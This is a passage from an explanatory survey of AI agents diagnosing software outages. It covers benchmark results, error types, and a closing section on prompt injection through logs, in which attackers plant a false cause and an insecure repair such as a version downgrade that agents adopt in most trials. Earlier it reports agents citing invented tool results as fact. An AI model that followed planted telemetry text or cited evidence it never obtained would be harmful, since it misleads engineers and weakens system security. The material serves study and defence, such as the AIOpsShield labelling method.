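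Traversal also points out that OpenRCA leaves out releases, configuration changes and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), which often distinguish one explanation from another in real incidents. In the shop's case, the correct OpenRCA answer would be "payment service, high memory usage", because the possible reasons are faults such as memory or network trouble. A tool could score 100% on such questions without ever identifying a release to roll back.

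### ORCA-bench

In 2026, Traversal released a benchmark with researchers from Columbia University and Cornell Tech. The figures come from Traversal's summary, and the company has an interest in showing that general-purpose models do badly at the job its product does.

For *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues ran an online shop of 19 services for six days, producing more than 50 GB of telemetry. Agents query the telemetry through the same tools engineers use and can also read the shop's source code. Some of the 1,079 tasks begin with a precise report of which service is failing, and others with only "users are reporting site issues". The delay before anyone notices the fault ranges from minutes to many hours, and several faults may overlap.

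Some tasks contain no fault, and an agent that names any cause for one of them has raised a false alarm. OpenRCA cannot measure this error because each of its questions states how many failures occurred.

Of the five models tested, the best identified every root cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with vague reports, the best result was 10%. An agent that finds only one of two overlapping faults fails under this measure, although its answer could still be useful to an engineer.

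Without the source code, accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and implausible answers generally became more common. In the shop from the first section, for example, the telemetry shows that the payment service's memory is filling up, but the code shows that this happens because nothing ever deletes a customer record. A diagnostic tool that reads only telemetry may therefore do worse than the best ORCA-bench score suggests.

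The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of investigations, according to the longer summary. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, a shorter promotional version, gives the 40% in a sentence about the best model, alongside that model's success rate of about 25% on medium tasks. The two figures also measure different things. The best model failed about three-quarters of the medium tasks, but many of its wrong or incomplete answers may have been reasonable.

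The 1,079 tasks are not all independent evidence. They cover only six days, or one task every eight minutes on average, and some faults go unnoticed for hours, so many tasks must draw on the same stretches of telemetry. A model that misreads one stretch could fail several tasks for the same reason.

Gong and colleagues argue that accuracy would be even lower in real companies, whose systems are larger and change all the time. That seems plausible, but one of their reasons supports the opposite conclusion. Agents in the benchmark start with no knowledge of the organisation or its past incidents, and a company can give them both. The results for RCAFlow suggest that doing so could help a lot.

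### Written incident reports

CloudIR-Bench, from October 2026, tests diagnosis without telemetry. Tran and colleagues collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed the sentences that gave away the cause, because engineers had written the reports after solving the incidents. GPT-4.1 then summarized the rest, and eight models were asked to explain each incident from its title and summary.

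The models reply in free text because there is no list of possible answers. To mark thousands of replies automatically, Tran and colleagues used four scores from earlier research that compare the wording of each reply with the cause in the original report. BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, even with other words in between. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words' meanings in context.

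None of these scores measures whether the reply names the right cause. In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours because of a configuration change in a load balancer, a system that distributes incoming traffic among servers. A model's reply scored well even though it wrongly described the failed uploads as "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database".

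Tran and colleagues explain that these reports often have the form "A due to B", where A is what customers noticed and B is the cause. The summary given to the model already includes A, so the model can repeat A in similar words, add a vague B, and get most of the available credit.

The shop can show the same effect with ROUGE-L. If the two texts have *m* and *n* words and their longest shared series has *L*, one common form of the score is

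2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference is "Checkout became slow due to a payment release without a memory limit", which has 12 words.

| Reply | Words | Shared series | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout became slow due to a burst of customer traffic | 10 | 6 | 0.55 |
| The new payment version never deletes stored customer records | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |

The wrong reply scores more than five times as high as the right one. BERTScore would probably treat "version" and "release" as related, but the long match at the start of the wrong reply would also raise that reply's score.

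Tran and colleagues read 375 replies from three of the stronger models to see how many were right. They accepted 99, or 26.4%. Of those, 7 matched the cause precisely, 90 left out details and 2 contained factual errors. By contrast, every model's average BERTScore on every company's reports was between 77 and just over 82 out of 100. Reading that score as an accuracy rate would overstate the models' accuracy about threefold.

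The 276 rejected replies include 84 with invented or false content and 73 with faulty reasoning. Another 16 gave no cause for lack of evidence. Tran and colleagues counted those as incorrect, although giving no cause may be the best response when a short summary doesn't contain it.

The difference also affects the repair. Google's engineers fixed the upload failure by switching off attachments and undoing the configuration change. Someone relying on the model's reply would have had three broad areas to search and no specific change to undo.

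### Accuracy in company use

Companies that use these tools in real incidents report their own accuracy figures. In June 2024, Meta's engineers described an early tool that looked for the code change behind an incident. When they tested it on past investigations, using only the information available at the start, the responsible change was among its five suggestions in 42% of them. Diviner, the Meta agent described in the first section, found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases.

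It would be easy to conclude that Meta has improved by three percentage points in two years, or that Diviner is nearly twice as accurate as the best model on ORCA-bench. Neither conclusion follows, because a correct answer means something different each time:

| Test | Result | Evidence | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, original agent with GPT-5.2 | 22% | Telemetry, with a list of possible answers | Every requested element |
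| ORCA-bench, best model, medium difficulty | 25.3% | Telemetry and source code | Every root cause |
| CloudIR-Bench, three models | 26.4% | A short written summary | A person judged that the meaning matched |
| ITBench-AA, best model | 47% | An agent's investigation | The true cause, with deductions for extra ones |
| Meta, 2024 | 42% | Information available at the start | The true change among five suggestions |
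| Meta, Diviner | 45% | Live incidents | The exact cause, in scored cases |

The 2024 tool was counted as correct if any of its five suggestions was right, so its first suggestion may have been right in nearly 42% of the investigations or in far fewer. Diviner's 45% for exact causes is therefore a stricter result, and the improvement between the two tools could be much larger than three points.

The choice of incidents matters just as much. Companies can score a diagnosis only when somebody has established the cause, and those incidents may be easier to diagnose than the rest. If a tool were right in 45% of scored incidents but only 20% of an equal number of unscored ones, its overall accuracy would be 32.5%. Benchmarks also select their incidents. Xu and colleagues, for instance, removed failures whose recorded cause didn't show up in the telemetry, but a real team can't exclude such outages.

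In live use, the tool can influence the answer it is later scored against. An engineer who has read a confident diagnosis may look for evidence that supports it and record it as the cause in the incident review. Scoring the tool against that review then counts a mistake shared by the tool and the engineer as a success. Testing the tool on incidents that people solved before it existed avoids this problem, but a newer model may have been trained on published reports of those incidents. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out for their benchmark.

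For these reasons, a team choosing between two tools has to give both the same incidents and the same evidence, and mark them by the same rule. It learns the most from incidents where only one tool is right. Suppose that, out of 50 incidents, tool A alone is right in 12 and tool B alone in 4. A is then ahead by 16 percentage points, but two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

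## How a model arrives at a false root cause

An accuracy score shows how often a tool is wrong but not how it went wrong. Researchers find that out by reading the transcript of each run, which contains the model's reasoning, its queries and the results. Riddell and colleagues did this in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* and sorted the errors into 16 types. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, sorted the errors in a different set of runs into 12. The two lists overlap a lot.

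### Seven common errors

A web shop's new payment release fills the payment service's memory, so calls from checkout time out. An agent can misdiagnose this outage in several ways.

A model may attribute a fault to the service that logs the most errors. For example, it may place the fault in checkout because checkout has logged 4,000 errors and payment almost none, even though checkout logs an error whenever payment fails to respond, and a stalled service may log very little. Riddell and colleagues describe a similar case in which a web service logs an error "in a downstream service" and the model still attributes the fault to the web service.

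An agent may *fix on its first hypothesis*. For example, it may know that slow checkouts often come from too many retries, count the retries, find thousands, and take this as confirmation. There would be thousands whether the retries caused the slowdown or resulted from it, so the count doesn't support the hypothesis. Riddell and colleagues call this anchoring. They distinguish it from a failure to update, as when an agent learns that nobody has touched the retry setting for a year and still reports that a change to it caused the outage.

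Sometimes the agent *chooses its evidence arbitrarily*. Suppose three copies of the payment service run side by side, and copy 1 showed memory trouble ten minutes before the others. The agent investigates copy 3 simply because copy 3 has a memory alert. It may then blame copy 3's machine, although the release put the same fault into all three copies. Riddell and colleagues expect an agent to begin with the earliest or most frequent alerts, or with a component that has alerts of several types. These are only rules for where to start, and an agent that treats the most frequent alert as the root cause is again blaming the most noticeable symptom.

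The agent can also find the right data and misread them. For example, the payment service's memory metric shows that 97% is in use, but the agent concludes, "Payment has 97% of its memory available, so it is healthy." In an example from Riddell and colleagues, a model misreads a fall in a memory metric as a sign of high memory use.

An agent that avoids all these errors may still *stop too early*. It may report, "Payment ran out of memory at 14:59. This is the root cause," without asking why the memory filled up. It will then probably recommend a restart instead of a rollback. Other agents stop before they have looked at enough of the system. Kim and colleagues saw agents examine only processor metrics and never query the network, although the prompt listed both.

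*Repetition* uses up the agent's steps without producing new evidence. For example, an agent searches for logs from "payment-service" when the logs use the name "payments". It gets no results and runs the same search again. After a dozen such searches, it reaches its step limit and has to answer from whatever it already has.

Finally, the agent may *invent a link between two real events*. A backup of the product database began at 14:55, and the timeouts began at 15:00. The agent concludes that the backup slowed down the disk that the payment service uses. Both events are in the logs, but the payment service runs on a different machine. Riddell and colleagues describe a model that attributes delays in a shipping service to one machine's disk activity, although the system map doesn't show the service on that machine.

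### Invented evidence and wrong inference

In all of these examples, the agent works from real records. It would have invented evidence if it had supported the backup story with a nonexistent disk alert from 14:57. Riddell and colleagues describe a less obvious form of invention, in which a model writes that it cannot call a tool, assumes what the tool would return, and later cites the assumed result as fact.

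An engineer can catch invented evidence by searching for the cited record. That search won't reveal a wrong inference drawn from real records, so she also has to check the order of events, the connections between components, or a rival explanation.

Kim and colleagues found "hallucination in interpretation" in 71.2% of runs, by which they mean that the model built a coherent explanation on real values that didn't support it. The figure doesn't measure how often the model invented records. Riddell and colleagues probably undercounted wrong inferences somewhat, because once their judge found invented evidence in a hypothesis, it skipped the remaining checks on that hypothesis.

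### One fault through four services

*Causely* (2026) describes a test in which a code defect made a payment service reject every transaction. The service did not crash or run short of resources, so it raised no infrastructure alarm, but the defect disrupted checkout, accounting and shipping.

The invented shop could have a similar outage. Checkout sends each order to payment and passes paid orders to accounting, which releases them to shipping. One morning, a new version of payment misreads currency codes and declines every card.

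```
10:02 payment     INFO   version 41 started
10:03 payment     INFO   card refused: unknown currency
10:03 checkout    ERROR  order failed: payment refused
10:08 accounting  WARN   no paid orders for 5 minutes
10:12 shipping    INFO   packing rules updated
10:20 shipping    ALERT  no orders to pack for 15 minutes
```

The only alert is about shipping, three steps away from the fault.

| Step | False inference | Sound inference |
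|---|---|---|
| Start | Shipping raised the alert, so look for a fault there | Shipping has no orders, so find out what supplies them |
| First link | The packing rules changed eight minutes before the alert | Accounting supplies the orders, and it had none by 10:08 |
| Check | None | The rules changed at 10:12, too late to affect accounting at 10:08 |
| Further links | None | Accounting depends on checkout, whose orders failed because payment refused the cards |
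| Cause | The new packing rules | Version 41 of payment |
| Repair | Restore the old rules | Return payment to the previous version |

An earlier record from another service refutes the false inference, which is plausible because the change came before the alert and packing rules can stop shipping from packing. To make the sound inference, the agent also has to read routine messages, because payment doesn't log its refusals as errors. An agent that searches only for errors and warnings would trace the failure no further than checkout.

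Even the sound inference isn't quite proof, because the card company could have changed its currency codes at 10:03, a minute after version 41 started. Sending a test order through the old version would help settle the question.

### Which errors go with wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues wanted to study reasoning separately from other skills, such as writing code to search raw files, so they gave each model prepared alerts from a single fault and access to a map of the system's components and connections. The model had to return three ranked hypotheses. Each had to name a component and a type of fault, trace a path from the fault to a symptom, and justify the answer.

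The experiments covered six open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), two versions of Qwen 3 (4 and 32 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) and Command R+ (104 billion). In the single-pass baseline, the model received all its input at once and answered without tools. In the ReAct design, an agent alternated between reasoning and calling a tool. In Plan-and-Execute, the agent wrote a plan, then carried it out and revised it along the way. DeepSeek-R1 took part only in the baseline because it couldn't call tools.

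The study comprised 48,000 simulated scenarios and 228 days of running time. These scenarios came from only 300 fault cases, 152 from a test system called MicroSS and 148 from OpenRCA's market data, so the models diagnosed each case 160 times on average under different conditions. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters was the best model overall. The table shows how often it named both the right component and the right type of fault:

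| Design | MicroSS, first answer | MicroSS, any of three | Market, first answer | Market, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 31% | 36% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| ReAct | 29% | 35% | 3.5% | 8.8% |
| Plan-and-Execute | 24% | 30% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Random guess | 2% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The market system is harder partly because it has 60 components and 15 types of fault, compared with 24 and 5 in MicroSS. The agent designs brought little or no gain in accuracy, and Plan-and-Execute did worse than ReAct on both systems. Small models often couldn't follow Plan-and-Execute. With that design, 77% of Llama 3.2's runs ended in an execution error, as did 87% of the smaller Qwen 3's.

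Agents did produce plausible paths more often. On MicroSS, Llama 3.3 included a valid path among its three answers 61% of the time in a single pass, 73% with ReAct and 78% with Plan-and-Execute. But a path counted as valid if its connections existed on the system map, even if the fault had not travelled along them. Llama 3.3's full diagnoses were right only 29–31% of the time.

Riddell and colleagues developed their 16 types of error from 170 transcripts:

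| Group | Errors |
|---|---|
| General | Invented evidence; cause placed after its effect; unsupported causal link; weak evidence; anchoring; logical fallacy; self-contradiction |
| Specific to diagnosis | Misread metric; blaming the component that reported the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without reason; arbitrary choice of evidence |
| Procedural | Failure to update; treating assumed tool results as real; excessive speculation; repetition; arithmetic error |

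GPT-5 then labelled the errors in 3,073 transcripts. The average transcript contained about five types of error. To check its labels, two of the researchers reviewed 30 transcripts. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. This is high, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it measures agreement between the two researchers or between them and GPT-5. Thirty transcripts can also contain only a few examples of the rarer errors.

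To measure how strongly an error goes with wrong answers, Riddell and colleagues compared *p₁*, the share of correct answers when the error is present, with *p₀*, the share when it is absent:

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

relative risk = p₁ / p₀

For example, if models were right in 18% of runs with anchoring and 36% without it, the risk difference would be −0.18 and the relative risk 0.5.

Four errors were most strongly linked to wrong answers: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update. When any one of them was present, correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common (at least 45% in relative terms). Repetition, excessive speculation and assumed tool results were the strongest warning signs of an invalid path. When any one of these was present, valid paths were at least 29 percentage points less common.

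These associations don't prove that the errors caused the wrong answers. A difficult incident can make a model both repeat itself and fail, and weak models may do both more often. The judge's instructions also refer to the right answer, which the judge was supposed to use only as context. If access to the answer made the judge more likely to find fault with wrong diagnoses, the associations would look stronger than they are.

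For some errors, the measure is unreliable. Runs that blamed the component that reported the symptom were correct more often, and so were runs with weak evidence. Riddell and colleagues explain that a run counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as containing the error if any of the three had it. A model with a good first answer could therefore pick up the error in a far-fetched third answer that the task required. The study can't show how much harm is done by blaming the component that reported the symptom.

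### Errors that persist across models

Kim and colleagues ran OpenRCA's original agent on all 335 failures with each of five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B, Solar Pro 2 and Claude Sonnet 4), for 1,675 runs in total. Depending on the model, between 3.9% and 12.5% of the answers were fully correct.

A programming agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 read the transcripts and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant component. Kim and colleagues report that they checked its classifications, but they give no rate of agreement. Seven of the 12 types concern the work of a single model, and one run can contain several of them:

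| Error | All runs | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted data | 71.2% | 66.9–79.5% |
| Incomplete exploration | 63.9% | 53.7–73.5% |
| Symptom named as cause | 39.9% | 34.2–45.4% |
| Faulty code | 27.2% | 1.8–65.5% |
| Only one source of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2–39.3% |
| Wrong time window | 23.3% | 14.0–33.9% |
| No check against another source | 18.6% | 11.9–35.4% |

Three more types of failure arise between the agent's two parts, the planning controller and the code-writing executor. The executor's code did not match the controller's instruction in 18.8% of the steps examined. The controller repeated a failed approach in 8.3% and misinterpreted the executor's results in 3.4%. The last two types are running out of memory and running out of steps.

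Misinterpreted data and incomplete exploration were common in every model. Kim and colleagues conclude that the shared agent design is the main problem. That doesn't quite follow, because the five models also worked on the same incidents and may share weaknesses of their own. Separating these explanations would require running the same models in a different agent. Kim and colleagues also attribute misinterpretation to the way models generate text, which would make it a problem with the models rather than the agent.

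*Cloud-OpsBench* also provides evidence against blaming only the agent's design. It ran one model, GLM-5.1, in several designs on a different set of incidents, and accuracy stayed about the same. Traversal argues that nobody could identify certain OpenRCA causes from the telemetry, so some failures may have had nothing to do with the model or the agent.

### Right answers with incomplete evidence

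An agent can make several of these errors and still name the right cause. *Cloud-OpsBench* measures this by recording which evidence each agent collected. It uses saved states of two test systems, OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket, each captured after a fault was introduced into the running system. Every agent can query the same saved incident, so differences between agents don't come from differences in the fault. The benchmark has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault, and each case lists the facts that an investigation should establish.

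In one TrainTicket case, the agent starts with only a report that payments are failing. It has to find out that the payment service depends on the order service, then read the order service's logs, where it can see a database rejecting every write. An agent that skipped these steps could still pick the right answer, because it receives a list of possible components and fault types.

On average, eleven models correctly named both the component and the fault in 59% of OnlineBoutique cases and 49% of TrainTicket cases. The best scores were 78% and 68%. GPT-5 gave a correct answer with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases. Because GPT-5 scored no higher than 78% and 68%, at least two-fifths of its correct answers on each system lacked part of the evidence.

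When the researchers inspected individual runs, they found agents that had submitted the right cause without tracing the failure to the affected backend, or without making the checks that would confirm it. Some of these agents may have recognised a familiar pattern instead of guessing. Either way, the transcript would not give an engineer enough evidence to justify a repair.

This problem also occurs outside incident work. *DataTrace* describes AgentLens, a study of programming agents. In that study, 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, had reached the solution through a chaotic or unverified process.

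The OpenRCA group tried to make lucky answers easier to spot. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rules could match or beat advanced diagnostic methods on existing tests. A tool could therefore score well on those tests without tracing how a fault had spread.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the path from fault to symptom as well as the cause. Its method, *forward verification*, starts from a fault that the testers introduced and works from cause to effect. In the shop's four-service outage, a tester would know that version 41 refuses every card. She would check whether checkout's orders then failed, whether accounting stopped receiving paid orders, and whether shipping ran out of work. Each confirmed effect adds a link to the path. The new packing rules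 are left out because they are not an effect of the fault. This is easier than working backwards from the shipping alert, but it requires a known cause, so nobody can use it to diagnose a live outage.

Across the 500 incidents in OpenRCA 2.0, 11 models named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases on average, but connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. The models therefore had no verified path in about a fifth of the cases where they named a correct service (14.5 of 76 percentage points). They named the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases, so most answers with a correct service also left out a cause or added a false one.

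A path can also be partly right. OperationsPAI's *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (2026), a smaller collection of test cases, gives each answer an F1 score for its graph of causes. Suppose that an agent traces the shop's outage from payment to checkout and then directly to shipping, leaving out accounting. If the score counts links, one of the agent's two links is correct (a precision of 1/2), and the agent has found one of the three true links (a recall of 1/3). The score is

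F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

The agent named the right service, so a test that looked only at the cause would give it full marks.

### What might reduce each error

*Repetition* has the clearest remedy. In OpenRCA's original agent, the controller received only a summary of the executor's work, so it often couldn't detect that an instruction had failed. Kim and colleagues had the executor return its code, full output and error messages, and passed the controller's analysis to the executor. Errors between the two parts fell by about 14 percentage points with GPT-5 mini and 15 with Claude Sonnet 4, and runs took 22% less time. All four models tested solved more cases, but the numbers were tiny. Out of about 41 cases, GPT-5 mini went from 0 to 2 correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 to 3. Choosing another model can also help, even if it isn't a stronger one. Neither Gemini 2.5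 Pro nor the much less accurate Solar Pro 2 repeated itself in the original agent.

*Misreading data* is harder to fix. Kim and colleagues warned Claude Sonnet 4 about the common errors in one test and made it write a hypothesis for each kind of metric in another. The second prompt led the model to examine metrics it had previously ignored, but it still misread what it found, and neither prompt meaningfully improved accuracy. The tests used only 70 bank cases, of which the model would normally solve about three, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

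In *EviRCA* (2026), ordinary code detects and extracts the evidence, and the model does only the final reasoning. This should prevent faulty code and time zone mistakes, but the model can still misunderstand a correctly extracted signal. It also can't consider anything the code leaves out. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* describes this limit in GALA, a system that ranks possible causes statistically before language models reorder them. GALA's accuracy depends heavily on whether the first ranking includes the true cause.

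To counter *anchoring*, Riddell and colleagues suggest making the model consider several explanations early. They didn't test this, and results from Kim and colleagues' hypothesis prompt show that listing more possibilities isn't enough if the model then misreads the evidence. *Arbitrary choice of evidence* showed no clear pattern across models and differed little between ReAct and Plan-and-Execute, so Riddell and colleagues recommend explicit guidance on which alerts to examine first. This is plausible, given RCAFlow's large gain from rules about particular systems.

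Stronger models are not clearly better at avoiding the *loudest symptom*. Among the five models that Kim and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest accuracy but also named a symptom as the cause least often. Changing the agent's design may help more. *PRAXIS* (2025) combines telemetry with an analysis of the program's code, and its reports classify services as root causes, symptoms only or unrelated. In one example, it correctly identified a recommendation service that tried to read nonexistent fields as the root cause, and marked two front-end services as symptoms only. In the shop's outage, an agent that had to classify all four services would at least have to explain the accounting service's missing orders before it blamed shipping.

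A system map can rule out only some *invented links*. It would rule out the backup explanation, because payment and the product database run on different machines, but not the packing rules explanation, because those rules belong to shipping and can affect shipping. Only the timestamps refute the second explanation, so Riddell and colleagues recommend automatic checks against the order of events as well as the map.

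A team may have to change the agent, not just the model, to reduce *stopping too early*. When *Cloud-OpsBench* compared agent designs, the completeness of GLM-5.1's evidence varied substantially, but its accuracy did not. Designs that used more computation weren't consistently more accurate or more thorough. *STAR* divides a diagnosis into evidence, hypotheses, analysis and decision, and tries to repair the stage where an error began, because an early mistake can corrupt everything after it. An agent that had stopped at "payment ran out of memory" would need to go back for the release record, since rewriting the final report would not help.

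## Text planted in telemetry to steer the diagnosis

The agents in the previous section went wrong on their own. A stranger can also plant a false root cause in the telemetry, where an agent will read it as evidence. In the first section's example, a malformed delivery note blames the web shop's database version and recommends an insecure older one.

### How a stranger's text gets into the records

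When a request fails, programs usually record what the customer sent along with the error, because developers need it to investigate. A failed login leaves the attempted username in the log, and a request for a missing page leaves the requested address. Pasquini and colleagues point out that well-designed applications do this on purpose. An attacker can therefore put text in the log by sending a request that fails, without an account, a password or access to the logging system. *LogJack* (2026), which tested eight models on planted commands, describes the same weakness in cloud logs.

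*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the security log fields that an attacker can fill, including web addresses, attempted usernames, submitted form contents and the name a browser reports for itself. Security tools record suspicious requests by design, so a single request can carry both an attack and text that plays it down.

Applications differ in how much text from requests they keep in their telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues sent malformed requests to three test applications and counted the telemetry entries that contained their text. For every 100 requests, they found about 75 such entries in a social network, 22 in a hotel booking system and 5 or 6 in an online shop. One request can produce several entries.

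Error-tracking services give attackers a second route. To report errors directly to a service such as Sentry, a program running in a customer's browser needs a key, which outsiders can find. Sentry's documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes the key as safe to publish because it lets people submit events but not read any. That restriction keeps strangers from reading the shop's error reports, but it doesn't protect a model that later reads what a stranger has submitted. The attacker doesn't even have to cause an error, and can invent a whole report instead of filling in one field of a real one.

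### The difference from log forgery

Log forgery is a much older attack. The attacker sends characters that break the log's format, such as a line break, so that one entry looks like two and the second seems to come from the system. Other versions cut an entry short to hide what happened. Programs can prevent this by converting such characters into harmless codes and enforcing a strict format.

The delivery note passes a format check because it is correctly formatted and the log accurately records what checkout received. Only the explanation inside the note is false, and checkout cannot verify it.

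Correct formatting also protects a model less than it protects an ordinary program. The program reads the entry field by field, which keeps the delivery note separate from the rest. A model often receives the entry as plain text and has to infer which words came from the customer. Pandey and Bhujang exploited this with text that imitated the end of a log record, followed by a reassuring verdict. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, how to respond to simulated attacks on a server. When no defence was in place, the planted text led the model to give unsafe advice, usually to do nothing, in 39% of cases.

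### A test of the attack

Earlier studies of poisoned telemetry assumed an attacker who had already broken into part of the system. Pasquini and colleagues, in work presented at USENIX Security 2026, assumed an attacker who can use only the public side of a service and doesn't know which model reads its logs.

A tool called AIOpsDoom automates the attack. It explores the public pages of a service and sends requests that are likely to fail. The requests contain a false cause for the errors and a proposed repair that would weaken the system's security. Enough failed requests will also set off an alert that starts the agent, so the attacker can cause the incident that the agent investigates.

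The researchers attacked three applications from the AIOpsLab test environment: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They tested each application with two agents, ReAct and Flash, and ran each agent with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent install software from an untrusted source, return to a version with a known security hole, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

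A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the agent's proposed repair matched the planted one. Another model, o4-mini, made this comparison. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements and found no mistakes. Overall, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials:

| Condition | Trials | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 60 | 97% |
| Online shop | 60 | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 60 | 82% |
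| ReAct agent | 90 | 91% |
| Flash agent | 90 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 84% |
| Return to a vulnerable version | 60 | 93% |
| Untrusted software source | 60 | 88% |
| Weaker security setting | 60 | 88% |

The attacker doesn't need to plant much text. The online shop recorded the least planted text per request, but the attack still succeeded there in 92% of trials. Most of the failures there happened because the agent never came across a planted entry among the ordinary telemetry. The hotel system recorded more, but only in traces, as part of web addresses, where encoding replaces spaces and punctuation with codes. Agents often ignored the garbled result. Across all three applications, agents recognised the text as malicious in only a handful of trials.

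The 90% success rate comes from tests on three applications that had no fault. The only problem was a flood of bad requests, and the correct diagnosis was that somebody was sending them. The experiment therefore measures how readily an agent accepts a false explanation for an incident that the attacker has staged. In the shop's real outage, the agent would also see a memory metric at 97% and a release that morning, and nobody has measured how often it would still accept the planted note. The success rate also counts proposals, which an engineer reviewing them could still have refused to carry out.

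The attack doesn't depend on an alert. Pasquini and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the agent inspected the system without any report of a problem, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. They used Flash with GPT-4.1, the pair that had been least vulnerable in the main experiment, where it accepted the planted repair 82% of the time.

### Why an explanation works better than an order

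Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary injection phrases from public sources, of the kind that tell a model to ignore its instructions or play a character without rules. They attached a harmful repair to each phrase but left out the false cause. They tested the phrases under conditions that favoured the attacker, using the social network, the ReAct agent and GPT-4o with its external safeguards switched off.

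None of these attempts succeeded. In 54% of them, the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. In 43%, it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, usually related to the failed requests. In the remaining attempt, the agent ran out of steps.

An order to ignore instructions conflicts with the agent's task, and developers train models to resist such orders, but a false cause fits the task. The agent is looking for a cause and a repair, so it can accept a log entry that supplies both and still be doing what its user asked. Pasquini and colleagues call this *adversarial reward-hacking*. Reward hacking means meeting the stated goal of a task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose, and here the attacker provides the shortcut.

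The weaknesses described in the previous section make the shortcut more attractive. The planted text gives an agent that tends to settle on its first hypothesis both a hypothesis and a repair, and it needs no interpretation, unlike the payment service's memory readings. Downgrading to an older version may have worked slightly better than the other two repairs because it looks like a rollback, which is routine in incident work, but the difference was only three trials in 60.

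The text also looks odd, since repair advice doesn't belong in a log field meant for a username or product number. GPT-4.1 seems to have detected this more often than GPT-4o, but it usually still accepted the advice. Commercial injection filters also missed the text.

Pandey and Bhujang asked GPT-4o mini for advice on a response. Without a defence, direct orders to disregard instructions worked in 9% of cases, while false claims to speak for the security team worked in 34%. A false claim to be a developer was among the ten phrases that failed in the study by Pasquini and colleagues, but they ran each phrase only three times, and the two studies used different models and tasks. That failure therefore does not establish that agents are immune to false claims of authority.

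### True details around a false cause

In one trial, the attacker planted text that blamed the web server's software in general terms. The agent blamed the same software in its report but added the exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents adopt the false cause and then elaborate on it with facts about the system.

They interpret this as the agent trying to put the incident in context. That makes sense, because an agent writing a useful report on a particular system will look for details about that system and has the tools to find them. They don't report how often this happened or test what prompts it.

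Accurate details that the agent adds to a planted claim make the report more dangerous. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "Checkout is failing because database version 8.4.2 on server db-2 rejects the new order format." The engineer on call looks up the server and version and finds that both are correct. She may trust the diagnosis more because she thinks no outsider could have known them, but these details show only that the database exists. The only evidence that it caused the errors is the text planted in a customer's delivery note, which the report may not mention.

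### Replacing the text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes all text that outsiders can write, without trying to judge whether it is malicious. They assume that a customer's exact words rarely matter to the diagnosis.

The team prepares the defence before it puts the agent into use:

1. A program lists the places where the application accepts input, and developers add any it has missed.
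2. The program sends a harmless marker, a unique string of characters, through each of them.
3. It then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including slightly altered copies. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider's text could turn up too.
4. A language model turns each of these entries into a template. It writes a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts, and gives each part a name such as "username". The parts that contained the marker count as untrusted. For strictly structured records, ordinary code derives the template, and the model only supplies the names.
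5. Code tests each pattern and sends it back to the model if it fails. To keep the pattern from depending on what the marker looked like, the model works from five copies of the entry with different random characters in the marker's place.

No text from outsiders is present during this preparation, so an attacker can't influence the model that writes the templates. The first three steps are useful even to a team that never installs the rest, because they give it a list of the records that outsiders can write in.

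Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield sits between it and the telemetry. When an entry matches a template, the defence replaces the untrusted parts with neutral labels. In the shop, one line would change like this, with the words in square brackets standing for the attacker's text:

```
Before:
15:02:11 ERROR checkout  invalid delivery note "[false cause and harmful repair]"

After:
15:02:11 ERROR checkout  invalid delivery note "DeliveryNote#12"
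```

The agent can still see when the error happened, which service logged it and which field caused it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can distinguish one note that failed 400 times from 400 different notes. Engineers can read the original words in the stored log.

The preparation produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks, none succeeded, because the defence had replaced every planted text before the agent read it. This result should therefore depend much less on the choice of model than the 90% does.

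### What the labels cost

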